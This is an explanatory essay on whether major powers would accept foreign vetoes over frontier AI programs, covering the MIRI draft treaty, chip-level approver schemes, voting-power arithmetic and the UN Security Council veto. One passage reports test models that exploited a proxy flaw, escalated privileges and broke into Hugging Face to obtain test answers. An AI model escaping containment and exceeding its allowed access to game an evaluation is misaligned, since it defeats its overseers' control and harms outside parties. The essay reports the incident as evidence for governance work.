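# Whether Major Powers Would Accept Foreign Vetoes over Their Frontier AI Programs

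## Frontier AI programs and the proposal to let other states stop them

Frontier AI development is the work of building the most capable AI models that current technology allows. Private companies in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI are some months behind. Some researchers believe this work could end in a catastrophe that would cross national borders. They have proposed international agreements under which others could require a state to stop its frontier AI program, which includes both public and private development. A halt is a binding order to stop such a program. A foreign veto is the power of another state, or of a body the state does not control, to prevent that state's AI development from going ahead.

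### What goes into a frontier model

A company trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust, step by step, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers ("weights") that determine how the model behaves. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, that the chips perform. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs on the order of 10^15 a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about thirty years, or a thousand of them under two weeks, if the chips never idled.

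The figure of 10^24 FLOP comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The treaty would prohibit any training run above that size, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require neither for smaller runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the ban would have covered both, though not by much. The developers of many other models publish too little for a confident estimate.

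Better algorithms and data produce more capable models from the same amount of computing power, so a compute threshold that looks strict today will allow stronger models each year. AI systems now help find those improvements. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though code shipped is a loose proxy for research progress. The concern is that this trend leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's researchers do not think anyone has reached that point, but they warn that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

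Frontier AI programs are privately owned, unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own and operate, as Aaron Scher of MIRI noted in a talk (Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). A government that accepted a halt would do so on behalf of companies and their investors, and would have to enforce it at home. The US government has already shown that it can do something similar. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. But those orders concerned access to finished models, and they came from the companies' own government.

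### The size of the American lead

How much each side would lose from a halt depends partly on who is ahead and by how far. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent Chinese models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

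In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding, but the strongest American models were still well ahead on cyber tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was therefore premature. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), puts the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance, but that figure does not show how many months apart they are.

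The newest reports suggest a wider lead. American companies have been making distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one) harder, and since November 19, 2026 a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI has missed the November date for its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that the lag could reach nine months. These are forecasts, and The Business Times relies on anonymous sources, so seven months still seems the best working figure, though there is some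 reason to expect it to grow.

Most of these comparisons use released models, but in July OpenAI was testing a stronger model than its best public one. The gap between the American and Chinese programs could therefore be larger than released models suggest, unless Chinese developers have unreleased models that are just as far ahead of their public ones.

### Why some researchers want a power to halt

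The main argument concerns loss of control. A model's behaviour emerges from training, and nobody can yet read the weights well enough to say why a model made a given choice. Scher and colleagues argue that a system far more capable than people at every cognitive task, and with goals its makers did not intend, could permanently disempower humanity. They think developers are not on course to solve this problem in time and that stopping is the only acceptable response. Experts disagree about how likely the danger is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

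An incident in July 2026 made the worry more concrete. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, gained higher privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after inferring that it might hold the test answers. This is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its own models, but much weaker evidence of a takeover risk, since the models seem to have been aiming only for a high score.

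A separate concern is that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models to launch large-scale cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One country's safeguards do not protect it from another country's models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the British and American tests, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it.

Another risk is war. Scher and colleagues warn that AI capabilities that undermine nuclear or other deterrence could give a threatened state a reason to strike first. A runaway system would harm both powers, but a decisive military advantage would harm only the one that lacked it. The two powers therefore have different incentives, and the leading state may see the prospect of such an advantage as a reason to continue.

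People inside the companies share some of these fears. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause, and they disagree about what they did ask for. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed on the grounds that a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty to halt development would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

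### Why one country's pause is not enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The six-month estimate roughly equals the American lead and depends on Chinese developers keeping their pace without newer American models to learn from. The reported effects of the distillation crackdown suggest they might slow down somewhat. Even so, a long enough American pause would leave China ahead and the dangerous work still going on.

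Companies face the same problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to suspend their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its appeal, but no laboratory paused because, according to Lawfare, none could be confident that the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else, according to the newspaper Dawn. It favours a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stop under the same conditions. That September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about countries, saying that America could not pause because China would not.

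### What a halt would cover, and how states would check it

A halt could cover new training, research, and the use of existing models. Limiting only training compute would slow progress but not stop it, because algorithms and data would keep improving. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using current models. Scher says in a talk that this allowance suits a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once someone has, use must be restricted too, because running the model is then part of the danger. Automated research also makes it harder to separate permitted use from banned research, since a model that its owner may lawfully run can also do AI research.

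No state is likely to stop its frontier AI program just because a rival promises to do the same. If the rival continued in secret, the state that stopped would fall behind and be no safer, so every serious proposal includes verification, which lets states check that others are keeping an agreement. The narrow supply chain for AI chips makes this easier. Nvidia designs a large share of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes key machines for the process. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processor components. Large data centres are also hard to hide. One Nvidia H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town.

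Scher and colleagues propose that states locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take around two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to pass 10^22, so small hidden clusters threaten the monitored tier far more than they threaten the outright ban.

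Inspectors would also have to know what the monitored chips are doing. The chips could report their own workloads, but a government that owns them might tamper with the reports. Inspectors could instead restrict the data flowing between groups of chips, which cripples a large training run but barely affects the running of a finished model. They could also repeat a sample of the declared calculations to see whether the results match. Scher describes all of these methods as early-stage work. Research is even harder to police because it leaves little physical trace. The proposed tools are mostly interviews and whistleblowers, and Scher concedes that this is one of the plan's weak points. The weakness matters more as automated research accounts for more of the progress in AI.

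### A stop that someone else chooses

If verification worked, would a major power accept a binding stop that it did not choose at the time? Much of the public argument about "pausing AI" concerns arrangements that would require less of a state.

A voluntary pause leaves the decision with whoever pauses. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training their new models after the July 2026 hacking incidents, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Neither company needed an outsider's consent to stop or restart. A government could likewise suspend its national program and resume when it liked.

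A state that accepts a fixed limit binds itself, but it knows when it signs what it is giving up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty of this type, in which the signatories cap the computing power that anyone may use for training and raise the cap as agreed conditions are met. Nobody in such a treaty can single out a rival's program and order it to stop. A signatory could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

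A foreign veto lets another government, or a majority of several, decide after the treaty is in force that a program must stop. The state concerned may dispute the evidence, and the timing may suit its competitors. In the most drastic version that Finke mentions, the signatories jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt the others' development by withholding its key. Finke does not count on such a mechanism existing. Without one, states would obey mainly to protect their reputations.

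A fixed limit can also turn into a foreign veto over time. If raising the cap requires approval from an international council of experts, a state that believes the danger has passed still cannot proceed without that approval, and Finke expects governments to resent this as a limit on their sovereignty. The MIRI draft also allows changes to its thresholds after it takes effect. A signatory's commitment therefore depends less on the number in the text than on who can change it and by what vote.

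## The right to stop a program and the right to block a stop

The word "veto" covers two opposite powers. A right to stop lets a state halt someone else's program or refuse the approval it needs to proceed. A right to block a stop lets a state prevent others from ordering a halt. China would hold a right to stop if it could switch off an American data centre, and the United States would hold a right to block if it could strike down an international order to switch off the same data centre. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have a right to block. Their attachment to it is weak evidence that they would accept a foreign veto over their AI programs, because a government can consistently want a right to block for itself and dread a rival's right to stop.

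### What a "no" vote protects

The sociologist James Coleman studied a similar pair of powers in voting bodies generally. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed how voting rules distribute the power to initiate action and the power to prevent it, and how much power they leave the body as a whole. He found that the Security Council's original structure nearly immobilized it. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, writes Coleman's measures as simple fractions. In a body of n members who each vote yes or no, there are 2^n possible combinations of votes. Let w be the number of combinations that pass a motion, and h the number in which one particular member's "yes" turns failure into success. Then:

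- the body's power to act is w / 2^n;
- the member's power to prevent action is h / w;
- the member's power to initiate action is h / (2^n − w).

A member whose vote is needed to pass any motion scores 1 on prevention, but it can still score close to zero on initiation because it also needs the others' votes. If the motion is to order a halt, the power to prevent action lets a member block the halt, while the power to initiate action lets it stop the program. But if the motion is to let a training run go ahead, whoever can defeat it can stop the program.

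A "no" vote preserves whatever happens when the motion fails. In Coleman's example, retold by Leech, any one farmer beside a stream can decide alone to pollute the water, but a collective effort to clean it up would probably need a majority. Frontier AI development is similar today, since any capable state can go ahead alone and nobody can stop it without a further agreement. A treaty that required approval before each large training run would reverse this default, so a single refusal would keep the program idle.

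### Decision rules and their errors

A decision rule can fail by producing a wrongful halt, where states stop a program that posed no real danger, or a missed halt, where nobody stops a program that posed a real one.

States with large programs most fear a rule that lets any one party order a stop. Leech compares this type of rule to a fire alarm, which one person can raise without asking anyone. Any state can have its program halted against its will. Necessary halts are rarely missed, because all the parties would have to overlook the danger or keep quiet about it, but a single mistaken or self-interested party can cause a wrongful halt.

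Requiring all parties to agree before a program proceeds also gives each of them the power to stop it. This rule is slightly harsher than the fire-alarm rule, which lets training continue until someone objects, because training must wait until everyone has signed. Wrongful halts are therefore even more likely, since a state can halt a rival's program by delaying its signature or asking for something in return, without having to claim that the program is dangerous.

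If all parties must agree to a stop, no voting party can have its program halted against its will. A wrongful halt of a voter's program would require every voter to make the same mistake, including the state running it. But dangerous programs are also more likely to continue, since a voting state can block a halt to its own. Consensus protects only the states that have a vote, so two powers deciding by consensus could still stop everyone else's programs.

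A supermajority rule lets most of the members stop a minority's programs. It should produce fewer wrongful halts than the fire-alarm rule and fewer missed halts than consensus, though a state without enough allies can still lose a vote. Weighted voting can behave like any of these rules, depending on how the votes are divided and how high the threshold is.

Whether one state can order a halt alone or needs others to agree greatly affects how often they make mistakes. For illustration, suppose two states judge each program independently, and each sees danger in 10% of harmless programs and 80% of dangerous ones. If either can order a halt, together they stop 19% of harmless programs and miss 4% of dangerous ones. If both must agree, they stop only 1% of harmless programs but miss 36% of dangerous ones. If there are fifteen such states and nine must agree, they stop almost no harmless programs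 and miss about 2% of dangerous ones.

That last result probably overstates the case for a large council with a middling threshold. Fifteen governments would mostly rely on the same few test results and intelligence reports, so their errors would coincide. They would also have interests in the outcome. A state trying to catch up might vote to halt the leader whatever the evidence, and the leader might vote against a halt it privately thought justified.

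In an agreement between the United States and China alone, a halt needs either one vote or both. Excluding the accused power from the vote leaves the other to decide alone. Any compromise between these two rules needs a third voter, whose judgment both powers would have to trust even though each suspects the other of trying to win that voter over.

### How many votes it takes to block

In a "k of n" system, a motion passes if it gets at least k of the n votes. A bloc can defeat the motion if fewer than k votes remain outside it, so the smallest blocking bloc has n − k + 1 votes. For example, if a motion needs nine of 15 votes, a bloc needs seven votes to block it, because a bloc of six would leave the nine votes needed to pass.

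*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the blocking number as n − k, one vote short of the correct n − k + 1. The error does not affect the paper's argument, but if a decision needed nine votes in a body of fifteen, a government that had bargained for exactly six votes would be unable to block it.

The table applies the formula to a council of fifteen members with one vote each. The last column gives Coleman's power of the body to act, the share of the 32,768 possible vote combinations that would produce a halt.

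| Votes needed to order a halt | Votes needed to block it | Combinations that produce a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 99.997% |
| 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 9 | 7 | 30% |
| 10 | 6 | 15% |
| 15 | 1 | 0.003% |

As Leech explains, counting every combination equally describes members' rights under the rule but does not predict how they would vote. The table still shows how quickly a body loses the ability to act as the threshold rises. Moving from eight votes to ten cuts the combinations that produce a halt by more than two-thirds and lets six members block a halt.

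### The American veto at the IMF

A state can hold a veto even if no rule mentions one. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, a simple majority can approve loans and many other matters, but major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes, depending on the issue. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that the United States has 16.5%. Any share above 15% is enough to block a motion that needs 85%, so the United States can do so alone. Blocking a motion that needs 70% takes more than 30% of the votes, so the United States needs other members to vote against the motion too.

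Leech writes that the designers of the system meant to guarantee the United States a veto over certain important decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) adds that the United States has let its voting share fall over time, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, but has taken care to keep the veto.

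The veto does not allow the United States to pass its own proposals, since it still needs another 68.5% of the vote from other members. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites earlier work by Leech, which found that the 85% rule severely limits the effectiveness of the IMF's decision-making and that American voting power, as measured by a power index, falls steeply as the threshold rises. A very high threshold lets smaller members block decisions too, and a veto is worth less when many others have one.

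Hidden vetoes also depend on voting shares that can change. China produced 17.7% of global GDP in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2000, and its IMF votes have not kept pace. GlobalCapital cites reports that applying the 2010 formula again would raise China's share by more than seven percentage points and lower the United States' share by about 2.5. That would leave the United States with roughly 14%, just under the share needed to block a decision. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, the current reform proposal would double the IMF's permanent resources without changing the distribution of votes, so the United States would keep its veto.

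A major power without a veto in a future AI body could set up another institution where it has one. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's dissatisfaction with its voting share in existing institutions was widely seen as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes, the largest share of any member. That is enough to block any decision requiring three-quarters of the total.

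If an AI council weighted votes by computing power and needed 85% to order a halt, a state with 16% could block a halt to any program, including its own. If the council instead needed 85% to approve a training run, the same state could block any run in the world. Shares of computing power can shift within a few years, far faster than the IMF revises its voting shares, so a state that accepted such a system because it held a blocking share could not count on keeping it.

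### Both powers in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives both kinds of veto to the United States and China. It creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are these two states, and a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring. Under Article III, the Council takes all proactive decisions by consensus, and each member may veto the technical body's decisions. Under Article IV, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either side may withhold approval or require modifications.

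Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. A Chinese inspector can prevent the run from starting by declining to sign. The American government apparently cannot overrule this, because its veto covers decisions by the technical body, and the inspector represents China.

After both inspectors have signed, the technical body can still order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until it considers the run safe. But the United States can veto the technical body's decisions, and Article III makes no exception for pause orders. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that any Council member can veto the body's rapid decisions, which supports this reading. China would then have a firm right to stop the run before it began, when there was little evidence about the model, but could lose the benefit of the technical body's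 pause once evidence of danger made a halt easiest to justify. This may be a drafting oversight.

If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately tighten the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the limits on research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, and any member can block approval. It is unclear whether a member's general veto over the technical body also applies during the thirty days. If it does not, an official whom both powers appointed could halt some American or Chinese training for a month against that country's wishes, though that country could then block an extension.

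The outright ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, which covers most frontier training, is a universal halt because it binds every party. It is also a fixed limit that can become a foreign veto, since either power can keep the other's companies halted by refusing to raise the threshold. This is probably the most powerful foreign veto in the draft, although it looks like an ordinary consensus requirement. A state could not escape it quickly by leaving the treaty, because it must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, place its large chip clusters under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable.

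Article X allows a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that a party suspects of dangerous AI work, only if the Council approves it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each use their Council seats to block inspections of their own sites. A suspected country without a seat would have no vote and would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. The inspected state and the state that requested the visit must also both approve the inspectors, which gives the suspected state another chance to delay.

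Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function, so it is odd that their draft lets the two countries with the most advanced programs refuse them. This is partly offset because both powers run their own verification efforts and the technical body must give them everything it learns, unfiltered. If one power blocked an inspection, the other would still have these sources of information, and it might treat the refusal itself as evidence of a violation.

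The accused power can also block penalties, because the Council issues the orders to give up hardware and the calls for sanctions. But Article XII lets a party act without a prior vote if it has credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence. The party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy facilities by military force. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and if its consensus rule covers the review, an American or Chinese government could block a finding against itself. A party can therefore use force to stop a program that it would have little power to stop through a Council vote. This may help deter cheating between two nuclear powers, but it is a poor way to resolve an honest disagreement over whether a training run is safe.

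Scher and colleagues also mention mutual killswitches, which are much like the shared digital keys that Finke describes, but leave them out of the treaty text. If either power tried to withdraw, the other could use them to shut off its chip clusters permanently. This would be purely a right to stop, because the power using it would not need to win a vote and the target could not block it.

An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, treated the great powers very differently. Its Executive Council had five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states, each with one vote and no veto. Most decisions, including challenge inspections, needed a simple majority, so the United States would have needed seven other votes to be sure of blocking one. A majority of those present and voting could make an emergency change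 permanent, so with a quorum of ten, six votes could have kept a lower limit on training in force worldwide.

That version, however, made it easier for a program to get permission. A proposed training run counted as approved if the international agency did not respond within thirty days, although the agency could extend the period by giving notice. The November 2025 draft instead requires a signature from each power's inspector. Scher and colleagues therefore protected the United States and China from being outvoted, but let each block the other's training runs. They justify the smaller Council by arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties must consent to changes. Both points seem right, but they do not explain why a government that would refuse to obey a majority of fifteen would let a single inspector from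 its rival hold up its training runs.

### Approvers and expiring permissions

Aarne and Petrie would build the decision rule into the chips themselves. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed security processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and refuse to run computations that broke an agreed set of rules. A government could then no longer escape a halt just by ignoring it. It would have to defeat the security of its own chips, or build or find other chips.

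The same hardware can support either kind of veto, depending on how many approvals a chip needs to keep running. In one design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, chips need an operating licence, and each bloc of states can disable much of the others' computing power by withholding one. They do not expect states to use this power regularly. Its purpose is to give lagging states leverage to press a leader to slow down or share its technology. In another design, a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running, so each could protect its own program, and its friends' programs, from a shutdown by the rest.

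Their more detailed scheme relies on "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. The manufacturer builds the approvers' public keys into each security processor, which accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Any approver can therefore block a stricter rule, including one that would halt its own program. Aarne and Petrie see this as protection against abuse, since rules would reflect agreement about risk and not one group's political aims. They also acknowledge that the approver most willing to take risks sets the level of caution for everyone, and that each additional approver makes agreement slower.

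The rules also expire. An update might last three months, after which the chip locks down unless its owner installs a new one. This forces everyone to adopt the latest rules, but it also gives each approver a right to stop. If one approver refuses to sign the next set before the current rules expire, chips everywhere could lock down. Aarne and Petrie worry particularly about an approver that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips, because it could withhold its signature and disable everyone else's.

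Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. The fraction determines which kind of veto the approvers have. If one signature is enough, any approver can keep the existing rules in force, and none can shut the system down alone. If every signature is necessary, any approver can shut it down. With three approvers and a majority requirement, two signatures extend the rules, so two approvers acting together can refuse to extend them and make demands of the third. The correct formula gives the same number, 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

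Making extensions easy also creates a danger. After new evidence of risk, all the approvers might sign a stricter rule while one of them secretly signed an extension of the old rule for its own data centres. The others would believe they had agreed to a universal halt when one program was still running. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips report which version of the rules they are using, or designing the signing devices so that an approver cannot authorise two conflicting versions. Each measure has limits; for example, a government could claim that chips that failed to report had been lost in transit.

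According to Aarne and Petrie, major states would insist on being approvers rather than settle for votes in a k-of-n system because a state without enough votes to block would be exposed to collusion. The other states could write a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps because of an unrelated political dispute or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Such a rule would not have to name the state, and Aarne and Petrie know of no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutrality. They allow that states might accept a supermajority rule if they were unsure who would end up in the minority, because it could restrain any country that became too powerful. There is little such uncertainty today, since both governments know which of them leads.

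Smaller states would have less bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could share one approver's position, which would give the group a veto but let the other members outvote any single state.

After looking for ways to limit the power of a single refusal, Aarne and Petrie consider accepting it. If frontier AI could affect everyone's survival, they argue, one could reasonably require the consent of all major stakeholders before development continues. A veto that can stop the whole industry would be a way to obtain that consent, since a state that wanted to proceed would have to persuade the others. The argument is strongest for dangers that cross borders and weaker for economic and military advantages, where an approver could withhold consent simply because it stood to lose from a rival's success.

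Aarne and Petrie think a veto would be more workable if it covered only chips used for AI research and development, while hospitals, businesses and other users kept running existing models on separate chips under a fixed set of basic rules. This would greatly reduce the damage from a refusal, but the main difficulty would remain. When they discuss such rules as a fallback, they expect that major states would still find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

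## The Security Council veto and the attempt to lift it for atomic energy

The UN Security Council is probably the only existing body that could lawfully order a state to halt its AI program without that state's consent. It cannot give such an order to the United States or China, because either could veto it. In 1946 the United States proposed suspending the veto for atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. No other negotiation has come as close to asking a great power to accept foreign control over its most important new technology.

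### How the veto works

Five of the Security Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5). The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes, including those of all the permanent members. In practice the Council treats only a vote against as a veto, although the article, read literally, would also let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining. A United Nations commentary on Article 27 lists early cases in which permanent members abstained.

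Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, the most forceful of which fall under Chapter VII. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, it may call for provisional measures, order members to cut trade and communications with the offending state, or use armed force. A government cannot object that the matter is domestic, because Article 2(7), which otherwise keeps the UN out of domestic affairs, makes an exception for Chapter VII enforcement. It cannot rely on a conflicting treaty either, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority.

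A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement and mostly produces recommendations. Chapter VII has no such rule, so a permanent member may vote on binding measures against itself.

Coleman's measures of voting power show how much the veto matters. A motion passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members support it. If every member votes yes or no, a motion passes in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, or 2.6%, compared with 30% under a plain nine-of-fifteen rule. A permanent member scores 1 on the power to prevent action, while an elected member scores about 0.1. On the power to initiate action, even a permanent member scores below 0.03.

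Each of the P5 can also block any change to the veto. Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter takes effect only after two-thirds of the UN's members, including every permanent member, have ratified it. In 1965 an amendment enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, but it did not change the veto.

The Soviet Union and then Russia have used the veto well over a hundred times since 1946, and the United States has used it more than eighty times. China has used it much less, and France and the United Kingdom last cast one in 1989. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a call for a ceasefire in Gaza that all fourteen other members supported. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any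 veto to debate it. The debate may embarrass the state that cast the veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations and cannot revive the resolution.

### A condition of joining

According to a United Nations history, Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin agreed on the Council's voting procedure at Yalta in February 1945 and called a conference in San Francisco that April to draft the Charter. Smaller states there wanted to know which decisions the veto would cover. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable home from Australia's delegates, reported that New Zealand had put this question to the four sponsoring governments (the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China). Only the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, answered, giving his personal opinion that the veto could not prevent the Council from investigating a dispute.

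The sponsors took a harder line in a joint statement on June 7, 1945. They argued that an investigation could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so the permanent members had to agree from the investigation onwards, although a party to the dispute would abstain at that early stage. If members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, a permanent member could veto that preliminary decision too. The sponsors said they could not be expected to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter under a decision they had not supported.

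The US government wanted the Security Council veto as much as Stalin did, though Americans sometimes blame it on him. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes the historian Ruth Russell on American experts' long search for a formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let others send American forces into an unknown future war. Officials also assumed that Congress would never give so much authority to an untried organisation. Secretary of State Cordell Hull had told senators in 1944 that the veto was in the UN plan mainly because of the United States.

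Two senators, the Democrat Tom Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg, were on the US delegation in San Francisco. Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the smaller states to show them that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter. The threat that the United States would stay out was believable because the Senate had kept it out of the League of Nations a generation earlier. The Senate approved the Charter that July by 89 votes to 2.

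### An order to halt an AI program

Nothing in the Charter prevents the Council from treating an AI program as a threat to the peace. If it concluded that a laboratory in South Korea was about to train a model that might escape human control, nine members, with no permanent member voting against, could require the government to suspend the training run. If the government refused, the Council could order every UN member to stop selling the country AI chips and to cut its data centres off from foreign networks. As a last resort, it could use force against the site.

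Permanent members could also use their vetoes to protect other countries' programs, so the Council could stop only programs that no permanent member wanted to protect. The United States, for example, could veto an order to halt an ally's program, and it might have a commercial reason to do so if American companies owned the data centre.

The veto is a serious objection to using the Council as a model for AI. The most capable programs are American and Chinese, so the Council could stop the laboratories in third or fourth place but not the leaders. A halt that applied only to the followers would increase the leaders' advantage, so elected members would have little reason to vote for it.

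Defenders of the veto reply that great powers join only bodies that cannot coerce them. The history of 1945 supports this fairly well, at least for the United States. But this explains why the veto exists and does not make the Council any better at stopping an American or Chinese program. If the reply is right, the two leading states would probably not join an institution with the power to halt their programs.

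Once those two states had agreed to stop, the Council could still help keep developers elsewhere from catching up. If the other permanent members consented, a single Chapter VII resolution could extend the halt to every country, which would avoid separate negotiations with nearly 200 governments.

Before voting for such a resolution, a state would need to consider how it would end. A resolution without an end date stays in force until the Council passes another one to lift it, and any permanent member can veto the second resolution. The United States could agree to a universal halt and then find that China, Russia or even France could keep American companies idle for as long as it liked. The United States' own veto would no longer protect it once the halt had passed. If the resolution had an expiry date, any permanent member could veto its renewal.

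### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

When the UN set up its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, only the United States had the bomb. The State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to decide what the country should propose. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report appeared that March.

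The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police national atomic programs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and carry out every activity with a direct military use. National governments could still run power plants and do peaceful research under licence, using "denatured" material that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. Violations would be much easier to detect because only the Authority could lawfully operate a dangerous plant. Inspectors who found anyone else operating one would not need to work out what it was for.

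The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff knew enough to recognise cheating. It would spread its plants among several countries. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period's lessons for governing AI, explains that this was meant to reassure each state that no country would be left holding all the plants if the Authority collapsed.

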